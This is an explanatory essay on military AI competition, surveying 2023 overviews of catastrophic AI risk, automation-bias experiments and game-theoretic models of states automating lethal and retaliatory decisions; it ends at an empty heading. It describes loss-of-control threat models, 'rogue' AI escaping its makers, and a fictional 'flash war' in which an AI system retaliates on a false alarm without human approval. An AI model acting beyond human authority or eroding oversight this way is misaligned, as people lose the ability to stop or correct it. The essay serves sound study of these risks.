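# Military AI arms races and the surrender of human control in the 2023 overviews of catastrophic AI risk

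## What did the 2023 overviews say about military AI?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, steer drones and missiles, attack and defend computer networks, and suggest plans to commanders. In 2023 several widely read surveys described ways AI might cause a catastrophe, and each touched on military competition. A shared concern is that rival states may hand more and more decisions to machines, largely because machines are faster than people. In the fullest version of the argument, automated forces then start or widen a war before anybody can step in.

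### The texts and their readers

Dan Hendrycks published the earliest of these overviews, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), in March 2023. He argued that competition among companies and armed forces acts on AI systems much as natural selection acts on animals, spreading the designs that beat their rivals, whether or not they serve people well. Hendrycks heads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and usually writes for machine-learning researchers, but he meant this paper for a wide audience. Most of its worked examples are commercial (advertising, web browsers, short-video apps), with military rivalry as a second source of the same pressure.

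Two more surveys followed in June. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), short for "a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI", uses a decision tree to sort large-scale harms by accountability. Its "State weaponization" branch covers cases where one identifiable group created the technology, expected a major effect on society and a substantial risk, intended harm, and acts for a state. Only one paragraph in that branch discusses the danger of war. Critch and Russell write that nations might one day settle wars through drone battles without casualties, which would be an improvement, but that the same technology is close to drones that kill people en masse. Most of the remaining discussion concerns AI tools for negotiating peace. Critch (2023) announced the paper in a post, also titled *TASRA*, on a forum for alignment researchers, and hoped the paper would make the case for exhaustive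 risk analysis to the wider world.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (the Overview), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), has the longest discussion of war. All three worked at the Center for AI Safety, and they too wrote for the general public, with pictures, invented stories and a simplified style. They sorted the dangers into malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue" AI systems that escape their makers' control. The military section opens the chapter on races.

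*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) is a short consensus paper addressed to governments, companies and research funders. It was circulated in October 2023 and published in *Science* on 20 May 2024. Its 25 authors included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In the few sentences on war, the authors warned that AI could facilitate automated warfare, especially in the hands of a few powerful actors, and that armed forces, like companies, might have to reduce human checks on AI decisions or fall behind.

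The same month, the UK government (2023) published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November, with a notice that the text did not represent government policy. *Frontier AI* covers only highly capable general-purpose models, so it leaves out the narrow software that guides many weapons. It mentions armed forces mainly in stating that a loss of control could become catastrophic only if AI had some control over systems with large effects, "such as military or financial systems". The government's annex, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), repeats this condition for weapons and adds that many experts thought an existential threat, one from which humanity could not recover, was highly unlikely.

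Such surveys appeared that year because public alarm about AI had grown faster than public explanation of its dangers. ChatGPT had reached a mass audience, and in May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement, signed by leading scientists and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critch and Russell cite that statement and a joint call by the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng for a clearer account of the concrete dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues complained that existing accounts were scattered across papers written for narrow audiences.

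The five texts are not fully independent. Hendrycks wrote or co-wrote two of them, Stuart Russell co-wrote *TASRA* and the consensus paper, and Bengio led the consensus paper and sat on the panel that commented on the British text. All five argue from existing evidence, and none reports a new experiment or new data on armed forces. Their agreement shows that a line of thought had spread among prominent researchers, but it supports their claims less strongly than five separate investigations would.

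### Basic terms

Writers on military AI often describe human control in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system senses something, selects a response and acts. With a *human in the loop*, the machine cannot act until a person approves, as when software on a drone marks a truck as a target and waits for an operator to press a key. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles and an officer holds the cut-off switch. A person *out of the loop* can neither approve the machine's actions nor stop them, as when a munition has lost its radio link but still searches an area for anything that matches its target profile. Time matters as much as the formal arrangement, since an officer who has only two seconds to use a cut-off switch has little real control.

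Hendrycks and colleagues define a *lethal autonomous weapon* as one that can identify, target and kill without human intervention. Their example is a drone attack on retreating forces in Libya in March 2020, which they describe as the likely first use of a fully autonomous drone on a battlefield. States have not agreed a treaty on such weapons, and a United Nations conference in Geneva closed in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that the delegates settled for drafting an instrument of uncertain content and legal status.

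A conflict *escalates* when it grows in violence or scope, whether or not anyone wants it to. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped low-explosive depth charges as a signal to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The crew had no radio contact and could not tell whether a world war had begun, and the captain was ready to fire a nuclear torpedo in response.

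The same episode, which Hendrycks and colleagues recount in their introduction, also illustrates *nuclear command and control*, meaning the people, sensors, communications and procedures that a state uses to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. A launch needed the consent of the captain and the political officer, and in this account both gave it. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be aboard and persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow.

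People usually cede control to AI systems step by step and under pressure. According to Hendrycks, overseers usually check an AI system's output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the organisation drops the checks to save effort. In a military headquarters, officers might first examine every target the software proposes, later only one in ten, and finally read just a daily total.

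*Loss of control* is a condition in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, whatever the cause. An example would be an air-defence network that no government dares to switch off because the crews who could run it by hand have retired. The UK government named two ways this could happen. People may hand over decisions and find it increasingly hard to take them back, or AI systems may actively seek influence, which the handover would make easier. Security services have since adopted the term. The House of Lords Library records that in October 2025 the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, described autonomous systems that might evade human oversight as a potential future risk, and said he was not forecasting film scenarios.

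### The military section of the Overview

Hendrycks and colleagues divide their discussion of war into four parts, beginning with lethal autonomous weapons. They cite a series of virtual dogfights in 2020, in which an AI agent beat a human fighter pilot 5-0, and the Israeli military's use of an AI-guided drone swarm in combat in May 2021. These examples support the claim that militaries were taking steps towards autonomy, but they are weak evidence of how well an AI would perform in real flight or how far armed forces will go. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the existence of such weapons need not be a catastrophe, but could be an "on-ramp" to accidents, malicious use, loss of control or more frequent war.

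In cyberwarfare, AI could help attackers find more weaknesses in computer systems, run huge numbers of attacks at once and reach the machinery behind power and water supplies. It could even let them hijack an enemy's AI weapons. A Russian military unit had already broken into the Ukrainian power grid in 2015, leaving more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. The danger grows only if AI helps attackers more than defenders, and Hendrycks and colleagues said they did not know whether it would. The UK government was also unsure about the overall balance, but thought defence might lag in the short term.

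Hendrycks and colleagues make most of their argument about human control in the part on automated warfare. They argue that AI speeds up combat, which overtaxes human commanders, who then need more AI to keep up. If several states also adopt automated retaliation, in which a system counterattacks when it detects an attack, without a human decision, a false alarm could start a real exchange. They call this a *flash war*, a spiral of attacks and counterattacks too fast for people to interrupt. They consider it most dangerous where states automate decisions about nuclear launches. They also worry that commanders who ignore the laws of war could escape punishment by blaming their machines.

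In the last part, the authors argue that leaders who understood all this might still go ahead because a government may prefer some risk of human extinction to near-certain defeat. They add that a choice that looks rational to each state can be disastrous for all of them together. They compare this to the Cold War, when neither superpower wanted the danger of nuclear weapons but each kept building more for fear of falling behind. A short fictional story, "Automated Warfare", then follows two sides from cautious use of AI advice to a war triggered by a malfunction.

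The section also argues that AI makes governments more likely to go to war. An attacker that sends machines loses fewer soldiers, so its leaders face less opposition at home. Remote-controlled weapons already offer this advantage, but they need human operators and an enemy can jam their links. Autonomy could remove both limits. AI may also help a cyberattacker hide its identity, which weakens the fear of retaliation and makes the victim more likely to strike back at the wrong country. New weapons also make the balance of power harder to judge. A smaller state that adopts AI skilfully may overtake a larger one, and with no earlier war of this kind to learn from, a government may wrongly conclude that it would win. All of these effects could occur even if the machines worked as intended. However, lower casualties could also deter war, since a defender that risks fewer soldiers may be more willing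 to fight, and an attacker that expects stiff resistance has a reason to hold back.

### The argument as a chain

Most of this material fits into a single argument with six steps:

1. Rivalry: states fear that their opponents will gain a military advantage from AI, and none trusts the others to hold back.
2. Pressure for speed: AI shortens the time between detecting a threat and acting on it, so a force that waits for human judgement expects to lose.
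3. Delegation: armed forces give AI systems first advice to prepare, then choices to make, and in the end the authority to use force without approval.
4. Error: a system malfunctions, misreads its sensors or meets a situation that its designers did not foresee, and treats a harmless event as an attack.
5. Automatic response: the system strikes back at once, the other side's systems answer, and the exchange outruns the people who might have stopped it.
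6. Catastrophe or lasting dependence: the exchange grows into a devastating war, or, even without one, states come to rely so heavily on AI that they can no longer take the decisions back.

Of the two outcomes in the final step, a flash war requires every earlier step, but lasting dependence requires only rivalry, pressure for speed and delegation. Dependence could therefore set in during decades of peace, without any false alarms.

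Only Hendrycks and colleagues set out the whole route to a flash war, but the route to dependence on AI has broader support. Bengio and colleagues warned that AI systems will not need to plot for influence if people freely hand it over, and the UK government wrote that "economic and geopolitical incentives" may lead people to give up important decisions. Its annex lists overreliance among the proposed routes to disaster, with people granting AI more control over critical systems until they depend irreversibly on machinery they do not fully understand. Critch and Russell similarly describe firms that insist on human workers falling behind fully automated competitors and disappearing. They apply this to the economy, and armed forces might not behave the same way, because automating badly can lose a war, while companies usually risk only money.

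Hendrycks and colleagues do not estimate the probability of the whole chain. They describe their method as asking "what could go wrong?" and grant that some of their scenarios are likelier than others. A rough calculation is still possible. If rivalry is a given and each of the five later steps, up to a devastating war, has a 50 percent chance of following the one before, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. At 90 percent per step, it is about 59 percent. These inputs are illustrations, not estimates, but two people who both take every step seriously can still differ by a factor of nearly twenty on how likely the whole sequence is.

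## Why would armed forces hand over decisions they would rather keep?

### How speed feeds on itself

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that so many sensors now cover battlefields that commanders receive more data than they can read. AI systems sort the data, pick out patterns and propose responses, which lets a force act sooner. Its opponent then has less time to react and adopts similar systems. The fighting speeds up, so commanders on both sides have more events to assess and less time for each one. They now need AI to keep up with the enemy's AI as well as to handle the data. Hendrycks and colleagues think the cycle may continue until people can no longer assess the changing battlefield and must cede decisions to machines.

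When software speeds up the other steps, the pressure to go faster falls on the human one. Suppose a missile crew needs nine minutes to detect and identify a target, and the commander needs one minute to approve the shot. Dropping approval would save only a tenth of the total time. If software cuts detection and identification to ten seconds, the same minute of approval makes up about 86 percent of the total, and it becomes the obvious place to save time.

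The cycle works only where the faster side tends to win. A few seconds matter a great deal to a crew defending a ship against missiles, but hardly at all to a general deciding whether to besiege a city. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one general trend without separating such cases, and they support it with reasoning, not measurements of how far decision times have shrunk in actual fighting.

Military writers do reason this way, however. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, describes American fears that China is using AI to compress decisions beyond human reaction times, making hesitation a liability. When speed seems necessary for survival, forces may field systems before they fully understand their limits. The same text treats much of the ethical anxiety about military AI as misplaced, so its warning about haste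 doesn't reflect general opposition to the technology. It is evidence of what planners believe, and that belief may be enough to start the cycle, because a government that wrongly expects its rival to outpace it will still feel pressure to automate.

### The "Automated Warfare" story

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this mechanism with a short story about unnamed countries. Officials first give AI systems intelligence about their opponents' arms and strategies and ask for the most promising plan. The systems soon prove reliably better at such decisions than people, so the officials give them more influence. Meanwhile, international tension rises, and a new technology makes attacks faster and stealthier. Officers fear a surprise attack that would cripple them before they could respond, so they reluctantly give the systems more and more control over retaliation.

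At this point, each side would still prefer that every country automate less. Military leaders have stressed the importance of a human in the loop for years, and they understand that a malfunction could escalate into a war nobody wants. But they do not trust their adversaries to hold back, and a side that held back alone would face the surprise attack it fears. (The next section examines the game theory of this choice.) Each side therefore phases out human control in the name of national security, and over time machines take over more of the chain of command everywhere.

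Then a single system malfunctions, falsely detects an attack, and uses its authority to retaliate instantly. The other side's systems respond to this real attack, and waves of strikes follow. People try to find the cause, but they cannot see how the AI systems reached their conclusions. By the time they realise how the war started, it has ended and devastated both sides.

The officials in the story let machines influence planning because the machines plan well, and let them control retaliation because they are afraid. Only the fear explains why they give up something they would rather keep. An agreement between the rivals might relieve that fear, but it would not make a better planner less attractive. The early part of the story also assumes, generously, that officers can tell when a machine makes better decisions than they do. This would be hard to establish for a war between major powers,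 because such wars are rare and an exercise tests only what its designers thought to include.

### Cutting the cost of human checks

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar outcome that does not depend on split-second combat. They warn that armed forces may have to cut human checks or fall behind, because of cost as well as speed. Once AI systems work faster and more cheaply than people, human verification becomes an expensive part of the process, and a rival can save money by skipping it. AI systems could then end up filling critical roles even if none of them had sought power.

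Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and an analyst needs half an hour to check each one properly. Checking them all takes 500 hours of work a day, or more than 60 analysts on eight-hour shifts. A rival that checks one proposal in ten needs six or seven. Whether the rival gains depends on how many errors it lets through. Its commanders may accept the risk if two proposals in 1,000 are wrong, but if 200 are wrong, they will waste ammunition and kill civilians or their own soldiers.

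Bengio and colleagues give no military example. For this step they cite *TASRA*, which makes the argument about firms, and a 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues on harms from increasingly agentic algorithms. The comparison with firms is imperfect, since a defence ministry that employs too many analysts does not go bankrupt. In peacetime it could keep its checks for decades. The pressure to drop them would probably be greatest in a long war, when trained people run short and each side can see what the other gains by skipping them.

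### Removal, haste and deference

Armed forces can lose human control over a decision in three ways. They can remove people from the decision, or keep them in place but give them too little time to judge or let them fall into the habit of agreeing with the machine. Only the removal of people appears in the official description of a system.

Frank Kendall said, as secretary of the US Air Force, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, quote him in *Beyond Belief*. Kendall accepted that people could supervise an AI system, but he expected a force to lose if it tried to intervene. Deeks (2024), in *Delegating War Initiation to Machines*, writes that states may come to think they need autonomous systems even to start using force, because people would react too slowly to hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times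 the speed of sound. A government might see such a system as air defence, but Deeks argues that using it may in effect delegate the decision to go to war.

In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, stated the official American policy that a human is always responsible for the use of force. But an officer can be responsible for a system without approving each of its actions, so the military could keep this promise while removing humans from many decisions.

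The title of an earlier essay by Hill and Gerras, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, refers to a television comedy in which two workers cannot wrap sweets as fast as a conveyor belt delivers them, and start hiding the sweets in their clothes. In a future war, they argue, sensors and autonomous weapons will require decisions faster than officers can make them, and the officers will be unable to slow the pace. Delays will compound, because each later decision will depend on an older picture of the battlefield. Officers will improvise to clear the backlog. They might approve a bundle of AI recommendations without knowing what is in it, or change the system's settings without permission so that it shows them less detail or handles more cases by itself. A human will still formally be in the loop, but the machine will make most of the choices.

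Hill and Gerras add that such small deviations can combine into large failures, because the parts of such a system depend closely on one another. Their account is plausible, but it is mainly reasoning. Its most direct evidence is testimony from users of Lavender, an Israeli system for selecting targets, one of whom recalled spending 20 seconds on each target. This testimony shows that such haste can occur, but not how common it is.

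### Experiments on deference

People may also defer to a machine when they have time to think. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, which is relying on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies. The opposite is *algorithm aversion*, or rejecting an aid that would have helped. Complexity may encourage automation bias. Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity* describes people who give up trying to understand a complicated aid and trust it by default.

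Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person played ten rounds with seven or ten seconds per picture. In most rounds, the participant then received a suggestion from a supposed human analyst or AI algorithm and could keep or change the first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

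Participants switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with a suggestion. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI switched after 20 percent of AI suggestions, those with a moderate background after 25 percent, and those with the most after 16 percent. They attribute this pattern to overconfidence, since people with a little knowledge think they understand AI but do not yet recognise its limits. People who had failed every practice round switched after more than 25 percent of AI suggestions, compared with 18 percent for people with perfect practice scores. Switching was about 3.5 percentage points more common in harder rounds. These rounds allowed less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment cannot show how much of the increase came from haste.

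The 23 percent is hard to interpret as a measure of automation bias because it includes people who sensibly accepted a correct suggestion. It also appears to include rounds in which the suggestion matched the first answer, so people probably followed contrary advice more often than the figure implies. When the source had been extensively tested, participants switched more often for a human analyst than for an algorithm. They favoured the algorithm only when both were still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn see no reason why military personnel would perform this task differently from the public. However, the participants faced no military consequences, and soldiers who train together on one system for months may develop habits that a short survey cannot detect.

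Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested something closer to a lethal decision. In two experiments, participants classified ambiguous images as enemy combatants or civilians and chose whether to kill. A robot or on-screen agent then gave its opinion. Its disagreements were random, so they contained no information about the target, yet participants still reversed their identifications. These reversals are clearer evidence of misplaced deference than an overall switching rate, because participants had no good reason to follow the advice. A physical robot had no more influence than one on a screen, and the most humanlike virtual agent was trusted only modestly more than the least humanlike one.

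*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of moral advice, found more resistance. Participants considered military dilemmas with advice from either a robot or a person. Those advised by the robot often doubted that it understood morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. This is weak evidence against automation bias, because people who defer rarely describe themselves as doing so. People may also distrust a machine's ethics but trust it to identify objects. Their distrust would then protect less than it seems to, because the moral question is often settled by what the object is. An officer who would never let software decide whether to kill civilians may still accept its mistaken report that a truck is a missile launcher.

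Deference has also contributed to deaths outside the laboratory. In 2003, two accidents involving the American Patriot air-defence missile killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the missile's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that having a person in front of a machine can create "a false sense of security". More human control can also make an operation less safe. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick of an F/A-18 during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. Kahn still thinks that armed forces could manage automation bias better than companies do, because they control their own training and equipment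 testing. The low switching rate among participants who knew most about AI is consistent with this view, although Horowitz and Kahn measured knowledge and did not provide training. The catapult is also a favourable case, because a navy can repeat a launch thousands of times and correct the computer, whereas it has very few real warnings of a major attack to learn from.

### The objection that human judgment becomes more valuable

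Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment* in *International Security*, argue that AI makes people more important in war rather than simply replacing them as decision-makers. They treat a decision as a combination of data, prediction, judgment and action. *Prediction* means filling in missing information from the available data, and *judgment* means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. In an example from The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, an AI system can estimate the chance of rain, but a person must decide whether avoiding a soaking is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella.

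Suppose software estimates a probability *p* that a truck is carrying missiles. Let *B* be the benefit of destroying a real launcher and *C* the harm of hitting a harmless truck. A strike is worthwhile only if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means that *p* must exceed *C* / (*B* + *C*). If *C* is four times *B*, *p* must exceed 80 percent. If *C* is nine times *B*, *p* must exceed 90 percent. Better AI improves the estimate of *p*, but somebody still has to decide the values of *B* and *C*.

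The economic argument is that when a good becomes cheaper, the goods used with it become more valuable, as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. AI makes predictions easier to produce, so a force will produce many more of them, and people must decide what to do with each unless a commander can specify the judgment in advance. If *B* and *C* are the same for every truck, the machine can apply one order to thousands of cases. But somebody must judge again if *B* or *C* changes, for example when the truck stops beside a clinic or when peace talks begin.

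Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, apply this to the claim that AI will accelerate combat and cause accidental escalation. Earlier machines automated movement and firepower, and digital networks later automated the collection of information. Each change shifted human work to another part of the process and often increased it. They expect AI to do the same, with junior soldiers needing to question its data and understand the politics around them. An intelligent enemy would also avoid fighting the kind of war the software was trained for, by corrupting the data, adopting unfamiliar tactics or attacking the political unity behind the army's decisions. War could then become slower and less decisive.

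This is a serious challenge to the speed feedback, but armed forces may not supply more judgment just because it becomes more valuable. A careful check may be worth most in the middle of a crisis, when officers have the least time to make one. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that automated weapons may kill the wrong people or react to false alarms. Their argument explains why handing over such decisions would be a mistake, but rivals might still do so for the reasons Hendrycks and colleagues give.

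### The case for delegating lethal decisions

In *Beyond Belief*, Hill and Gerras argue that the United States should lead in developing military AI that makes lethal decisions independently. They say biology limits human thought and see no comparable limit on machines. They also expect future combat to move too fast for human approval to work. And they believe Russia and China have strong motives to develop such AI themselves. Both have shrinking working-age populations, and their rulers may prefer machines to soldiers who could turn against them. Fear of American technology would push them further. Hill and Gerras hope for new forms of arms control, but think Washington can negotiate them only from a position of strength.

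Their attitude resembles that of the leaders in the "Automated Warfare" story. They write that they take no pleasure in the conclusion and would prefer such weapons to remain in science fiction, but they recommend building them, largely because they expect rivals to do so.

Hill and Gerras also question the human judgment that Goldfarb and Lindsay value. In *Meat Versus Machines*, the first essay of the series, they cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that people develop reliable intuition only in a predictable environment, with repeated practice and prompt, clear feedback. War rarely provides any of these. Their absence also makes it hard to train and test a machine, which is Goldfarb and Lindsay's point about poor data. Hill and Gerras reply that newer AI systems can learn from few examples, and that a machine can survive a mistake that would kill a soldier. Even with these advantages,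 an army would not know whether its software would recognise a new kind of attack.

Hill and Gerras would settle the question with tests in which military AI must beat the best human experts in simulated battles. This is better than assuming that either humans or AI will win, but it makes failure hard to establish, because they would want probably decades of effort and at least hundreds of billions of dollars in spending before accepting that such AI cannot work. Their observations about overloaded officers also support limiting how many decisions a system generates, but they in effect reject this remedy because they assume that the enemy will not slow down.

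Heller (2023) argues on legal grounds that delegating decisions to machines is desirable in itself. He contends that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who sees clearly and acts rationally, while real soldiers are biased, frightened and tired. He thinks machines will eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that those laws were made for flawed human beings, and that a machine has no conception of the value of a life. If Heller is right, some armed forces may delegate without pressure from a rival, because they no longer think people should keep the decision.

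### Which military tasks each side describes well

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgment:

| Data | Judgment | Their example | What they expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Clear in advance | Logistics and administration | Machines have the advantage |
| Plentiful | Difficult | Intelligence and planning | People and machines work together |
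| Sparse | Clear in advance | Targeting errors | Automation is risky |
| Sparse | Difficult | Strategy and command | People have the advantage |

Their account fits strategy and command best. A government cannot learn from past cases what to fight for or when to compromise, and a delay of several hours is rarely decisive in such questions. Hill and Gerras are more convincing about defence against a large salvo of missiles or drones, where the defenders have a simple aim and only seconds to act.

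Planning lies between the two. According to *Military Strategy Magazine*, recent experiments at the Army War College found that large language models lacked reliable calculation, geographical reasoning and long-term memory. Newer models may not share these faults. A more lasting difficulty is the boundary between prediction and judgment, which is likely to blur, according to an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Software that ranks five plans has already weighed casualties against territory in some way, and a commander who picks the top one may adopt those values without noticing.

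Both accounts apply to offensive targeting. Hill and Gerras describe people working with too many proposals and too little time. Goldfarb and Lindsay explain why the resulting decisions would often be bad. Sensors may supply huge amounts of data without reliably showing who is a combatant, and the acceptable risk to civilians changes from one target to the next.

Retaliation against a surprise attack is even harder to automate. A government can easily write a rule in advance to strike back if the enemy attacks, but it has almost no data from real attacks to teach a machine to recognise one. Yet the pressure to automate is strong, because the government may have only minutes to respond.

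## Why might leaders accept a risk of extinction to avoid losing a war?

Leaders may automate retaliation because they underestimate the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues think some might do it even though they understand the danger, and they support this with a numerical example.

### Ten percent against 99 percent

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who think that giving weapons more autonomy means a 10 percent chance of losing control over weaponised superhuman AI, while holding back means a 99 percent chance of losing a war. In a variant, automated bioweapons research has a 10 percent chance of leaking a deadly pathogen. The researchers say that either accident could lead to catastrophe or even extinction, then treat the full 10 percent as a chance of extinction. They conclude that rational actors may accept this risk, since those who fight a war often see it as a struggle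 for existence.

The right choice depends on how much worse the catastrophe is than defeat, and on how much automation improves the chance of winning. Let *E* be how bad a leader thinks the catastrophe would be, *L* how bad defeat would be, and *q* the chance of losing the war after automating, if no catastrophe happens first. Holding back has an expected cost of 0.99*L*. Automating costs 0.1*E* for the risk of catastrophe, plus 0.9*qL* for the risk of surviving and losing anyway. It pays if

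0.1*E* + 0.9*qL* < 0.99*L*, which means *E*/*L* < 9.9 − 9*q*.

If automation guarantees victory (*q* = 0), it is the better choice as long as the catastrophe is less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat. If it only restores even odds (*q* = 0.5), the limit falls to 5.4. The example gives no value for *q*, but Hendrycks and colleagues also write that no side gains much of an advantage when all sides improve their weapons, which suggests the odds would be closer to even than to certain victory.

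The gamble is therefore rational for some leaders and not for others. A dictator who expects to be executed after a defeat, and who cares about little besides his own survival, may think extinction hardly worse than losing. For him *E*/*L* is close to 1, so it is rational to automate. Another leader might expect defeat to kill 2 percent of the population. Extinction would kill 50 times as many of that leader's own citizens, before counting foreigners or future generations. A defeated country can also lose its freedom, which narrows the gap, but the gap would have to be much narrower for the gamble to make sense.

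The result also depends on the assumptions that war is certain and that leaders believe the 10 percent figure. If the chance of war is only 10 percent, and automated forces are just as dangerous in peacetime, both limits fall to a tenth, 0.99 and 0.54. If leaders think the risk of extinction is 1 percent, automating for even odds is the better choice until the catastrophe is 49.5 times as bad as defeat. A leader who would never knowingly take a 10 percent risk of extinction might still take it because advisers underestimated it.

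### When both sides choose

The example has one decision-maker and an opponent whose behaviour is fixed. A simple game using the same numbers illustrates what changes when both sides choose. This game does not appear in the Overview.

Suppose two equal states are about to fight a war, and each must decide whether to automate without knowing what the other will do. Each side that automates adds an independent 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that destroys both. If there is no catastrophe, each side has an even chance of winning when both make the same choice, and a side that automates alone has only a 1 percent chance of losing.

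| A's choice | B's choice | Chance of catastrophe | Chance that A survives but loses | Expected cost to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 0% | 50% | 0.5*L* |
| Automate | Restrain | 10% | 0.9% | 0.1*E* + 0.009*L* |
| Restrain | Automate | 10% | 89.1% | 0.1*E* + 0.891*L* |
| Automate | Automate | 19% | 40.5% | 0.19*E* + 0.405*L* |

If B restrains, A does better by automating when 0.1*E* + 0.009*L* is less than 0.5*L*, so when *E*/*L* is below 4.91. If B automates, A does better by automating too when 0.19*E* + 0.405*L* is less than 0.1*E* + 0.891*L*, so when *E*/*L* is below 5.4. Both sides are worse off automating together than restraining together once *E*/*L* is above 0.5. These thresholds divide the game into four cases:

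| *E*/*L* | A's best choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Automate, whatever B does | Both automate, and both prefer this to mutual restraint |
| 0.5 to 4.91 | Automate, whatever B does | Both automate, though both would prefer mutual restraint |
| 4.91 to 5.4 | Do the same as B | Either outcome is stable |
| Above 5.4 | Restrain, whatever B does | Both restrain |

The second case is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both defect than if neither does. The claim that individually rational choices can be collectively disastrous is correct here. When both sides automate, they accept a 19 percent chance of catastrophe and still have only even odds in the war. If the catastrophe is twice as bad as defeat, each side's expected loss rises from 0.5*L* under mutual restraint to 0.785*L*.

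When *E*/*L* is between 4.91 and 5.4, the states play an *assurance game*, in which each will restrain if it is confident enough that the other will too. At an *E*/*L* of 5, A should restrain only if it thinks B is more than 80 percent likely to restrain. Above 5.4, A should restrain even if it knows B will automate. A would probably lose the war, but it fears that less than the extra risk of extinction from automating.

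On these numbers, a leader who thinks extinction is hundreds of times worse than defeat therefore has a clear reason to refuse the gamble. It would appeal to rational leaders only if they put a fairly low value on everyone else's survival or thought the danger was much smaller than 10 percent.

### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explains why states can end up in such a position even when none of them wants to attack. In a security dilemma, as he defines it, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but the large navy Britain needed to protect its shipping also threatened every country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade.

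Jervis describes the assurance game as a Stag Hunt, after a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will chase the rabbit, and if he voices his doubts, he gives the others a reason to leave first.

He thinks the dilemma comes mainly from the harm a state would suffer if it showed restraint and its rival did not. A state that can survive a broken agreement or a surprise attack can wait to see what its rival does, but one that might be destroyed has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Americans disagreed about how vulnerable they were when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was safe enough to let the Soviet Union take a temporary lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead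 would make catastrophe "all but certain". The Overview's example, with its 99 percent figure, assumes that leaders are in the position the supporters described.

Governments can also miss the dilemma by leaving mutual restraint off their list of options. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would. The leaders in the 10 and 99 percent example likewise compare automating with holding back alone, and don't consider that both sides might hold back.

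Jervis writes that the game becomes Chicken if a breakdown would be harmful enough. In Chicken, each side wants to exploit the other but would rather back down than have both defect. The two-state game above never becomes Chicken because it assumes that each side's accidents are independent. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that automated forces would react to each other's mistakes, which could make two automated forces far more dangerous than one. Suppose mutual automation carried a 50 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 19 percent. Then, for any *E*/*L* between about 1.6 and 4.91, each side would want to automate alone but would hold back if it were sure the other would automate. Each would therefore have a reason to automate first and make the decision look irreversible. A higher shared danger would discourage some leaders, but it would also give the more reckless side an advantage.

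Some of Jervis's conditions favour cooperation. Defecting is the only rational choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, but cooperating can be rational if the players expect to repeat it indefinitely. Inspections also help, as does dividing a large bargain into small steps so that cheating at any one step gains little. But automation makes inspection difficult. A rival can count missile silos from a satellite but cannot see whether the software controlling the missiles requires an officer's approval.

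### Kennedy's odds

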